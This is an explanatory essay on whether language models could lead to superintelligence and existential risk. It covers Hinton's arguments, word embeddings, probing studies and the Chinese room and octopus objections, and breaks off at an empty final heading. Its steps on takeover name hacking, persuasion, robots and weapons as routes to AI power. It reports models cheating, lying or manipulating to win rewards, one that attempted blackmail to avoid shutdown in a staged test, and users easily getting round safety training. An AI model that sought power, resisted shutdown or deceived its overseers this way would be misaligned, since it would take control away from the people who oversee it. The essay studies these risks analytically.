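# Do Language Models Lead to Superintelligence and Existential Risk? The Argument and the Objections

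## The argument in six steps

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and companies also use them to write software and operate computers. Some of the people who built the technology think that it or its successors could become more intelligent than human beings and take control from them. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Other researchers reply that a machine trained on how words follow one another learns only about words, or that current designs will not reach human ability. The argument for the danger depends on several separate claims, and the two sides often misunderstand each other because they are arguing about different ones.

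### How a language model is made and used

Engineers start by splitting text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all of today's models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. In these models, the representation of each token can draw on all the tokens before it.

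Pretraining sets the weights. Suppose a passage runs "the cat sat on the" and the next token in the original is "mat". If the network gave "mat" a probability of 1 in 10, its error is the negative logarithm of 0.1, about 2.3. If it gave "mat" a probability of 1 in 2, its error is only 0.7. An algorithm works out how a small change to each weight would have raised or lowered the error, and the computer adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens, and nobody tells the network what a cat is. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, stresses that these models start with nothing like a dictionary and never receive one.

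A newly pretrained network is good at continuing documents but not much use for anything else. Given a question, it may continue with five more, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train it further by reinforcement learning, or training by reward. In one form, people compare the model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Hinton told a Canadian Senate committee in February 2026 that testers try to get a model to say inappropriate things and training then discourages such responses, but that users can overcome this training fairly easily (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). In another form, the model attempts large numbers of mathematical or programming problems, a computer checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. The model can therefore be rewarded for a correct answer that no human has ever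 written.

Developers can still improve a model's performance after training. Run-time reasoning lets the model use more computation on a hard question, usually by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Tools connect its output to other software, so its text can start a web search or run a command on a computer. An agent is a model that works towards a goal in a loop, using tools.

"Language model" has two meanings, and many bad arguments come from confusing them. It can mean a pure text predictor, which has had only pretraining, or the kind of system people use in December 2026, which combines a pretrained transformer with reinforcement learning, run-time reasoning and tools. "It only predicts the next word" is a fair description of how the first is trained but a poor one of how the second is trained.

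### What the large words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as people across most cognitive work. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be much better than people at many tasks, because current models already are.

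Superintelligence means a system far more capable than people, but definitions differ on how much more capable. Hinton described it as "smarter than people" in an interview reported in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind set a much higher bar. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, so that they can't win by building a superintelligence first. A machine slightly smarter than any living person would meet Hinton's definition but fall far short of DeepMind's. Genewein and colleagues add that even a system that met theirs would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, because physics and the theory of computation would still limit it.

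An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including lasting loss of control over its own future. Unlike an ordinary disaster, it leaves no chance to recover and try again. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, uses a narrower concept, AI takeover. In his November 2026 lectures, quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he describes a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth and nobody can stop them. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but takeover and extinction are different events and need separate forecasts. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports two such forecasts. In September 2026 Christiano gave a 15%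 chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years, and in December 2024 Hinton gave a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within thirty years.

People could also deliberately use AI to do terrible damage, for instance by designing a virus. This could happen even if no machine had aims of its own, and the argument here does not cover it.

### The six steps

1. Relations between words carry knowledge of the world the words describe.
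2. Training on prediction, and then on solving problems, yields general reasoning.
3. The capability of these systems keeps growing until it matches people.
4. AI improves or multiplies itself until it far exceeds them.
5. Such a system could take power that people could not take back.
6. Its goals would lead it to do so.

Step 1 holds only if text records enough about the world for a learner to recover it from usage alone. Hinton is its chief defender. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, answers that the models are "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) pairs that rebuttal with a remark by Pope Leo XIV that comprehension comes from experience. If only step 1 is false, text alone doesn't teach a model enough about the world, but a developer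 might still reach the later steps with video, robots or simulated worlds.

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Step 2 assumes that the resulting skill carries over to problems whose answers a computer can't check. Without that transfer, training would produce a model with broad knowledge that is very good only at problems with checkable answers.

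Step 3 depends on whether more computation and better methods will keep improving capability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, the computation used multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They leave open whether capability grows in proportion or much more slowly. Christiano sees no evidence of a slowdown coming within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees because he thinks current designs are fundamentally limited. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also disagree, and expect AI to be a "normal technology" on the scale of the internet. Tim Dettmers of the Allen Institute makes a physical objection, that computing infrastructure may hit its limits first, according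 to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*.

Step 4 could happen through either of two mechanisms. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later made it central to the case for worry. The other is copying, since a company can run as many instances of a finished model as its computers allow. Both mechanisms have to outpace rising costs. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained accelerating growth is a strong assumption, and the computer scientist Cal Newport is also doubtful. If they are right, AI might match people and then improve at an ordinary pace, leaving time for laws and habits to adapt.

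Step 5 concerns the physical world, where governments have armies and people can cut the power to data centres. Christiano lists hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons as the ways an AI could overcome these obstacles. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the writer Scott Alexander disagree about whether greater intelligence brings that kind of power. One can consistently expect a machine to outthink every living scientist and still be stopped by physical barriers.

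Step 6 concerns motive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards extinction as the default result of superintelligence, hold it most firmly. There are two main arguments for it. The first is that almost any goal makes power and survival useful, so a capable agent seeks them whatever it was built for. The second is based on how models are trained. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that present methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. LeCun thinks bad aims are unlikely because someone would have to design them in. If only step 6 is false, humanity ends up with an immensely capable machine that does what people ask, which is roughly what the companies say they are building.

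Steps 1 and 2 describe one way of reaching powerful AI, but steps 4 to 6 would apply to powerful AI however it was reached. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has called large language models a "dead end" for superintelligence, as The Tech (2026) reported. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he presented his own vision of superintelligence and the architecture he thinks can achieve it. If he is right about language models, that changes which kind of system to worry about, and perhaps when, but it is not a reason to stop worrying.

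### Hinton's path from words to loss of control

Hinton has presented nearly the whole argument in public many times in 2025 and 2026. He usually begins with a tiny language model he built in 1985, which learned to turn each word into a set of features and predict the next word from them, according to the abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. He says today's models descend from it and understand language in much the same way as people do. This is step 1, where he puts most of his effort. When he gave the lecture in Toronto in June 2025, his former student Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, disagreed with him on stage about the machines' inner life and the size of the risk, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*.

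In his Senate testimony, he said that once people accept that the models understand, things become "much more scary", because such beings will overtake human intelligence within about twenty years. He based that date on what most experts believe. This forecast is step 3, and he holds it with some doubt. When Senator Sharon Burey asked what might slow progress, he said that those who expect cheap data to run out are probably wrong "but they might be right", and that the field may need new scientific ideas.

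He proposed a mechanism in New York in May 2026. A model can reason from things it already believes to a conclusion that contradicts something else it believes, and it can learn from the contradiction. Models could therefore become "hugely smarter without a lot more data", Lichtenberg reports him saying. This supports steps 2 and 3. It is most convincing in mathematics, where a contradiction proves that something is wrong, and less so in subjects where two sensible beliefs may be in tension without contradicting each other.

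Hinton bases step 4 on copying. Identical networks can each study different data and then average what they have learned, which may pass trillions of bits between them, while a human sentence conveys about a hundred. He made this argument in July 2025 in a conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, printed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In the same conversation he gave his version of step 6. He argued that an agent must be able to set itself sub-goals, as a traveller to another continent must first get to an airport, and that power and survival are useful sub-goals for nearly any goal. He pointed to a language model that had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off. That happened in a staged test, so it is evidence that a model can come up with such a plan, but weaker evidence about how often one would in ordinary use.

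Hinton's case is weakest at step 5. He compared today's AI to a tiger cub, charming now but dangerous when grown. When Thompson asked how the tiger would eat everyone, Hinton answered that digital minds share knowledge better and may come to see that they do not need people. This explains why they might be superior, but not how they would beat a government. Christiano's lectures, part of a series named after Hinton, cover that question in far more detail.

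Hinton's estimates of the risk have varied. He accepted 20% within twenty years when talking to Thompson, and in spring 2026 he said the risk was "optimistically" under 15%. He calls all such figures gut feelings, but he gives them anyway because, as he told his October interviewer, nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

### Two questions in one

Critics often say that the fear of superintelligence rests entirely on a machine that has only relations between words. Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton*, for example, complains that an audience accepted superintelligence as fact because Hinton said so, when the systems in question produce plausible links between words. This complaint treats two questions as one, though they can have different answers.

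The sufficiency question is whether relations between words are enough to produce dangerous AI. It matters for steps 1, 2 and 3, and for step 4 to the extent that AI research requires knowledge that text lacks. Even if the answer is yes, steps 5 and 6 would still need proof.

The harmlessness question, which bears on steps 5 and 6, is whether the danger disappears if a model has nothing more. Marcus's point about fiction is strongest if the threat requires a being with experiences and desires of its own, and Lichtenberg writes that much of the urgency would deflate if Hinton were wrong about beings. But a program can find a flaw in a bank's software whether or not it has experiences, and an agent with tools, unlike a character in a story, can send email.

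Christiano makes a related point in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans "very little chance of competing with it or controlling it". This counts against the idea that a machine must operate in the physical world before it can threaten anyone. It gives less support to the idea that training on text alone would be enough, because a data centre can also hold simulations, automatic graders and millions of practice problems. A critic could therefore show that a pure text predictor would never become dangerous and still have shown very little about the systems that companies are building.

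## What a model learns from relations between words

The idea behind step 1 comes from linguistics in the 1950s, when nobody could yet test it on a large body of text. Zellig Harris, an American linguist, wanted to describe languages purely by which parts occur alongside which others. He defined a word's distribution as all the words that occur around it, and where. *Distributional Structure* (Harris, 1954) compares "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". In a growing collection of English sentences, the first two words appear in almost the same places, except in sentences about the words themselves, such as "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name." "Lawyer" shares some of those places, but people rarely write that a lawyer examined their eyes. Harris concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", and researchers now call this the distributional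 hypothesis. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the oculist example to him, thought that nobody could establish such a correlation.

The slogan for the distributional hypothesis comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Textbooks usually cite Firth and Harris together, but Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, reread the originals and found two quite different theories. Harris considered only how words occur with other words. Firth started from what he called the context of situation, which included the people and objects present when someone spoke. A model trained on text can learn from the surrounding words, but it has access to the situation only where somebody described it in writing.

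Harris denied that the structure of a language matches the structure of the physical world, or of a person's experience, point for point. People have feelings they can't put into words, and their store of meanings grows while their language stays much the same. But he thought the match became much closer in connected discourse, especially in scientific reports and mathematical proofs. Language models train on whole documents, including many such reports and proofs.

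### Counting the company

The simplest way to use the hypothesis is to count. *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026), a set of course notes, gives the number of times three words occur in three documents:

| | Wine review | Botany text | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| grape | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| wine | 25 | 2 | 5 |
| tree | 0 | 18 | 1 |

Each row is a list of numbers, so we can treat it as an arrow and measure how closely two arrows point in the same direction. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for rows that point in the same direction and 0 for rows with nothing in common. It is 0.92 for "grape" and "wine", 0.47 for "grape" and "tree", and 0.09 for "wine" and "tree". By this measure, "grape" lies between "wine" and "tree", but closer to "wine".

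Raw counts have a flaw, which is that words such as "the" occur near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ ( P(w, c) / ( P(w) × P(c) ) )

Suppose a collection contains 1,000,000 word pairs, each made up of a word and one of its neighbours. "Coffee" occurs in 1,000 of them, "cup" in 2,000, and both in 100. If the two words were unrelated, they would occur together with probability 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002, or in 2 pairs out of the million. They occur together in 100, which is 50 times as often. The PMI is the base-2 logarithm of 50, or about 5.6 bits, where each bit stands for a doubling over chance. If they had occurred together in only 2 pairs, the PMI would be zero.

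### From counts to embeddings

A full table of such numbers is enormous and mostly empty. An embedding replaces each row with a much shorter list of numbers, chosen so that related words lie close together. Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, made embeddings popular. It learns its lists without calculating PMI. Each word gets two lists, one for its role as a word and one for its role as a neighbour. For each pair that occurs in the text, the program makes up k false pairs by drawing neighbours at random. To score a pair, it multiplies the word's list by the neighbour's list entry by entry, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the pair is real. Training adjusts the lists to raise that probability for real pairs and lower it for false ones.

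Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this game leads. With k = 5, training on the collection above would show the pair "coffee" and "cup" 100 times as a real pair. It would also produce the same pair as a false one about 10 times, since chance alone gives 2 for each round of random drawing. The best possible guess is therefore that the pair is real with probability 100/110. The guess depends on the total through the logistic function, and the total that gives 100/110 is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. That is also the natural logarithm of 50 minus the natural logarithm of 5, or in general:

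total for (w, c) = PMI(w, c) − log k

So a neural network that learns by guessing approximates the table a linguist would get by counting, with every entry shifted by the same constant.

The result is exact only if the lists are long enough to reproduce every cell, and in practice they aren't. Levy and Goldberg used the English Wikipedia, about 1.5 billion tokens, with a vocabulary of 189,533 terms. The full table has nearly 36 billion cells, and with lists of 500 numbers for every word and every neighbour, the method has to fit it into about 190 million numbers, roughly a 190th of the space. It can do this only by giving similar lists to words with similar rows. A closer fit to the table did not always make the embeddings more useful. When Levy and Goldberg compressed the table by standard algebra instead, the results were at least as good as word2vec's for judging which words are similar,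 but worse for analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen".

Embeddings let language programs generalise in a way that phrase-counting had not. Borchmann (2025) points out in *Language Models Model Language* that "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs" have nothing in common for a program that counts sequences. With embeddings, each word in one sentence lies near its counterpart in the other.

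### How attention makes meaning depend on context

Word2vec gives each word a single list of numbers, so a word with several meanings has the same list in every sentence. Harris had already noticed that words can be ambiguous. For example, someone heard saying they "bumped into a pole" may have walked into a post or met a Polish person.

Transformers deal with this through a mechanism called attention. Every token starts with a fixed embedding, much as in word2vec. In each layer, the model computes three new lists of numbers from the token's current list: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token to get a score. A standard function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The model uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values, and adds the result to the current token's list.

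In the sentence "She deposited the cheque at the bank", the scores for "bank" might be 2 for "cheque", 1 for "deposited" and 0 for "the", ignoring the other words. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the list for "bank" moves mostly in the direction that "cheque" supplies. In "They moored the boat at the bank", it would move in a different direction. A large model does this with many sets of queries and keys at once, in dozens of successive layers. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) contrasts methods like word2vec, which store one list for each word, with transformers such as Google's early model BERT, which usually produce several for each word.

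"Relations between words" in step 1 can therefore mean more than the pairwise relations in the table of coffee and cups. A transformer's prediction can depend on how all the words in a long passage relate to one another, so an argument that pair counts contain too little information to capture knowledge does not directly apply to transformers.

### Hinton's family trees

Hinton's theory of word meaning rests on the small network mentioned earlier, which he described in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). He drew up two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The trees contain 104 facts of the form "person, relationship, person", using twelve relationships such as father, aunt and nephew. The network received the first two terms and had to produce the third. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input made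 any two people more alike than any others.

The design forced the network to describe each person with only six internal units. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, Hinton looked at what those units did. One mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another recorded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and another recorded their branch of the family. None of this was explicit in the facts. No unit recorded the person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. But the first person's sex doesn't help predict the answer, because the relationship word already determines the answer's sex. An aunt, for example, is always a woman. One of the six units that described relationships did record the sex of the answer.

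Hinton held four facts out of training and trained the network twice from different random starting points. It got all four right the first time and three the second. Simple association could not have produced these answers, because during training the first person in each test had appeared only with other people, never with the correct answer. The results show that such learning is possible, but four questions and two runs are very little evidence, and the network did much worse when training left out many more of the facts.

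The units worked together through what Hinton called micro-inferences. For example, if the first person is old and the relationship is between people of the same age, then the answer is an old person. One such rule covers many facts, so a network with few units does better to learn the rule than to store the facts.

Hinton thinks this result reconciles two theories of meaning. Psychologists had described a word's meaning as a bundle of features, so that "lion" and "tiger" share being large, carnivorous and feline. The rival theory held that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. The network was given only relations between words and produced features from them. According to *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities* (Buntz, 2024), Hinton told a Las Vegas conference that today's models turn words into features, let the features interact, and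 use the result to predict the features of the next word. He said of this process, "that is understanding".

In his interview with Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton argues that training a model to predict the next word well forces it to understand. A program can predict badly with just a table of phrases, in which "fish and" is usually followed by "chips". The table doesn't help when the text so far is a new question and the next word begins the answer. The model also has no room for such a table, since by Hinton's figures the largest models have about a trillion connections and train on trillions of examples.

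Judging by Hinton's own experiment, "forces" is too strong. The network kept the features that helped with its task and ignored the sex of the first person, which did not help. Training on prediction rewards any structure that improves prediction, and how much of the world that includes has to be found out empirically. Hinton was more guarded in 1986, when he suggested avoiding awkward questions about whether the network understood what "old" means by just listing the people for whom a unit was active. Training would produce the same network if every name were replaced with a number. The network contains the structure of the two families, but nothing that connects that structure to any actual family. Philosophers call this missing connection grounding, and the Chinese room and octopus arguments against machine understanding rest on its absence.

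### What researchers have found inside models

Larger models are too complicated to inspect unit by unit, so researchers train a probe, a small separate program, to predict some property from the model's internal numbers. If a simple probe succeeds, those numbers contain the information in usable form. To show that the model relies on it, researchers must also change the numbers and see whether the output changes to match.

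Colour is a good test because a text-only model has never seen any. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the distances between colour words inside several language models with the distances between the colours themselves, in a colour space designed to match human vision. The two sets of distances matched better than chance would explain, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested directions. They showed models a few small grids written out in text, with labels such as "left", and then tested them on a direction whose label they had not shown. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 could often supply the missing label, even when Patel and Pavlick rotated all the grids consistently. It did much worse when they assigned the labels at random. This suggests that the model already represented the directions correctly relative to one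 another and needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid.

In their 2023 paper *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of MIT fed tens of thousands of place names to Meta's Llama 2 models and fitted a linear probe, the simplest kind, to predict latitude and longitude. With the largest model, the probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in the positions of places around the world that they had left out of the fitting. It did far worse within New York City. They found similar results for time, such as when historical figures died. When they left out whole countries, the probe tended to put them in the right direction from their neighbours but not in the right spot, so the probe supplied part of the map. A model could plausibly learn such a layout from text because neighbouring towns appear together in news reports, timetables and travel writing.

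The strongest evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any enemy discs trapped in between. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on about 20 million computer-generated games, written only as lists of moves. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, and its top predictions were illegal moves about 0.01% of the time. A probe could read the contents of the squares from the network's internal numbers with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered those numbers so that a disc appeared to have changed colour. The network's predictions switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, even for boards that no real game could reach. So the network was using its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

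Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in 2023 that a linear probe is enough to read the board from the network if it tests whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. A 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, found that the network works out the board correctly with many local rules that each cover a few situations, rather than with a single procedure.

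### Matching words to pictures

A text model's lack of grounding would matter less if the relations between words were enough to work out what each word refers to. In a text model, "cat" lies near "dog" and far from "ship". In a separately trained image model, photographs of cats lie near photographs of dogs and far from photographs of ships. Researchers can try to match words to pictures without captions by aligning these two patterns of distances.

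*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) surveys attempts to match words to images. Schnaus and colleagues first took ten categories, few enough for a computer to check all of the roughly 3.6 million possible pairings, and in the best case they matched all ten correctly. They then built an image classifier without using any labelled pictures. It scored 51.1% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing would score 10%. Aho and colleagues made the task easier by linking a few words to images in advance. Their program was then given two new words and two new images and had to choose between the two ways of pairing them. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known links and about 90% with 83.

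This method would fail on Hinton's two families, because their trees have exactly the same shape and the pattern alone doesn't show which is which. The vocabulary of a real language is far more irregular, so some pairings fit much better than others. A text model therefore contains some information about which things its words refer to, though someone still has to supply the pictures.

Du and colleagues compared two AI models with people, using 4.7 million judgments from both about which object in a group was the odd one out. Across 1,854 objects, the dimensions that best explained the models' choices were ones a person would recognise, such as whether something is an animal. The models' embeddings aligned closely with those drawn from the people's choices, and with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces or places. The match was much weaker when He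 and colleagues compared two kinds of word embedding with the electrical brain activity of people listening to stories. The average correlations were only 0.057 and 0.086, the higher figure being for embeddings that took account of context.

Researchers disagree about what the agreement means. Some think that text and image models are converging on the underlying structure of reality, which is called the Platonic representation hypothesis. Ramidi and Scharp accept that the models share a structure but reject this explanation. The structure might instead come from the way all embedding methods work, the way human brains divide up the world, or conditions peculiar to life on Earth. The objection is reasonable because people wrote the text and chose what to photograph. But it matters less for step 1 than for metaphysics, because a model with an accurate picture of the world as humans divide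 it up would know a great deal that is useful for acting in it.

### Good predictions from the wrong model

Keyon Vafa and colleagues have produced the best evidence on the other side. In 2024 they trained a transformer on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. It gave valid directions almost 100% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its answers included streets that do not exist, some of them at impossible angles. When they closed just 1% of the streets, so that the transformer had to find detours, its accuracy fell to 67%.

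Their 2025 paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, describes a similar test with planets. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems until it predicted the next positions almost perfectly. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have needed only a little more training to predict the gravitational force on each planet, but its predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues then used a program to search for the formula that best described the predicted forces. The formula made no physical sense, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. They also returned to Othello and retrained networks to predict the whole board. The networks often got the board wrong in ways that left the same legal moves available, because they had learned what mattered for the next move.

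This matches the family-tree result. Predicting orbits well doesn't require the concept of force, since Kepler could predict the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them. Training the network on prediction therefore did not require it to learn that concept. The result counts heavily against the claim that excellent prediction forces a model to learn the true causes. It also suggests that a model may fail in conditions unlike those of its training, as in the example of the closed streets.

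The orbit result is weaker evidence about whether a language model could work on physics, because the orbit network saw only coordinates, while a language model reads textbooks that state the law of gravitation and give thousands of worked examples. A language model may still be able to state the law but fail to apply it to an unfamiliar problem, and only testing will show how often that happens. Vafa's results are compatible with Li's. Networks trained on sequences do build internal models of what produced the sequences, and those models are as accurate as the prediction task requires, which may mean nearly perfect for a board game and badly distorted for a city.

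### What the text leaves out

Borchmann thinks the demand for grounding is mostly misplaced. He argues that to use "justice" correctly, a language model only needs to master the word's connections to "law", "fairness", "crime" and thousands of other terms, whether or not that amounts to human understanding. He concedes that a few words must get their meaning some other way, just as mathematics needs unproved axioms. His argument is convincing for abstract words but less so for "hot" or "heavy", because the colour experiments suggest that text conveys how sensations relate to one another but give no reason to think it conveys the sensations themselves.

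The more serious gap, for a machine that might do science or run a company, is that it can't make new observations. Text contains what people noticed and thought worth writing down. If two theories fit everything ever written equally well, somebody has to run an experiment to decide between them. Somebody also has to check whether a particular valve is open now. A pure text predictor can do neither. LeCun treats the limits of text as a reason to build a different kind of system, one that learns from video and other sensory data.

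A model with tools, by contrast, can receive a thermometer reading or the output of a failed program as text, but it needs enough structure from its training to interpret what it receives. The maps and the Othello boards are evidence that it may have this structure, while the taxi network shows that such a structure can look complete until something changes.

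## Is this understanding, and does the risk require it?

The taxi network gave nearly perfect directions, but its map was full of streets that do not exist, and it made mistakes when roads were closed. People who object that a language model "doesn't really understand" may mean that it has a hidden defect like this, which will sooner or later produce a mistake. Or they may mean that the model could get everything right and still understand none of it.

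Philosophers distinguish competence, which is reliably getting good results, from comprehension, which is understanding what one is doing. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, written instructions that a person could follow to produce moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that this person need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols stand for chess moves. With good enough instructions, the person would still win.

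### The Chinese room

The best-known objection is about understanding. In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it. Some people concluded that the program understood the story. The American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called their view strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying minds.

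Searle imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to pass out in response to the characters that people pass in, and he recognises each character only by its shape. The people outside are asking him questions. He supposes that he eventually gives answers as good as a native speaker's. The argument then goes:

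1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program and still understand no Chinese.
3. Strong AI is therefore false.

He meant this to cover every computer program, so it also covers neural networks, since a person could do their arithmetic by hand. At one multiplication a second, a person would need about 32,000 years to produce one token from a network with a trillion weights. Some critics reply that our intuitions about such outlandish cases are unreliable, and the time required gives their objection some support.

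The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which character means "hamburger". The philosopher David Cole objects that Searle still wouldn't be the one answering. If someone asked in Chinese what he had for breakfast or how tall he is, the replies would have nothing to do with Searle. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone else, whose existence depends on Searle's work. Searle had already dismissed a similar idea in 1980, saying that it begged the question and that by the same reasoning his stomach would understand things, since it also processes information in a sense.

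Cole's reply shows that even if Searle doesn't understand, something else in the room might, but it gives no evidence that anything does. No experiment could settle the matter, because both sides agree on every answer the room would give. Searle assumes from the start that the room answers as well as someone who understands, so his argument gives no reason to expect a computer to perform worse than such a person.

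### A dictionary with no way out

Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, accepted Searle's conclusion and asked what the room lacked. He considered someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters they can't read. Harnad thought this would be difficult for somebody learning a second language but impossible for somebody learning a first. Cryptologists manage something similar with ancient scripts because they already speak a language and know much about the world. He argued that symbols must get their meaning from something other than more symbols. If a system has only symbols, its meanings are in the heads of the people who use it, as a book's meaning is in its readers' heads.

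Harnad's solution starts with the senses. To tell two horses apart, a learner needs something like a copy of the shapes that each casts on the retina. To call an animal a horse, the learner needs a filter for the features that separate horses from mules and giraffes, and "horse" names whatever passes the filter. New words can then be built from known ones, so someone who knows "horse" and "young" can learn "foal" from a sentence. He suggested that neural networks could learn the filters, so he did not think grounding was beyond machines.

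A language model only partly fits this account. It is a neural network, but a pure text predictor receives only tokens and never sees a horse. The experiments that matched words to pictures without captions also suggest that the dictionary is less of a closed circle than Harnad supposed, since his first-language learner could make real progress with the dictionary and some uncaptioned photographs.

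### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied Harnad's worry to language models. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn that relation.

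In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers live on separate islands and chat by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it eventually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It handles small talk well, and when the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which her friend used to say. But then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a stick is. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

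Searle assumes perfect answers, but Bender and Koller think a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Evidence can count against this prediction, and the sensible advice about bears that chatbots give in 2026 does. The octopus heard only two people's gossip, while a language model trains on survival guides, physics textbooks and millions of conversations. Bender and Koller argued that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and a learner without meaning would have to memorise an infinite list of replies. But the family-tree and Othello networks showed that learners can do more than memorise.

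Bender and Koller were also writing about pure text predictors, which is what they mean by "language model". They say their argument does not apply to systems whose training includes more than form. They accept that a large collection of program code may supply partial grounding if it contains tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, though they think a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise those tests. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers goes much further in that direction.

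None of this refutes their definition. If meaning is a link to something outside language, then good answers from a pure text predictor show only that such answers don't require meaning.

### Meaning without a body

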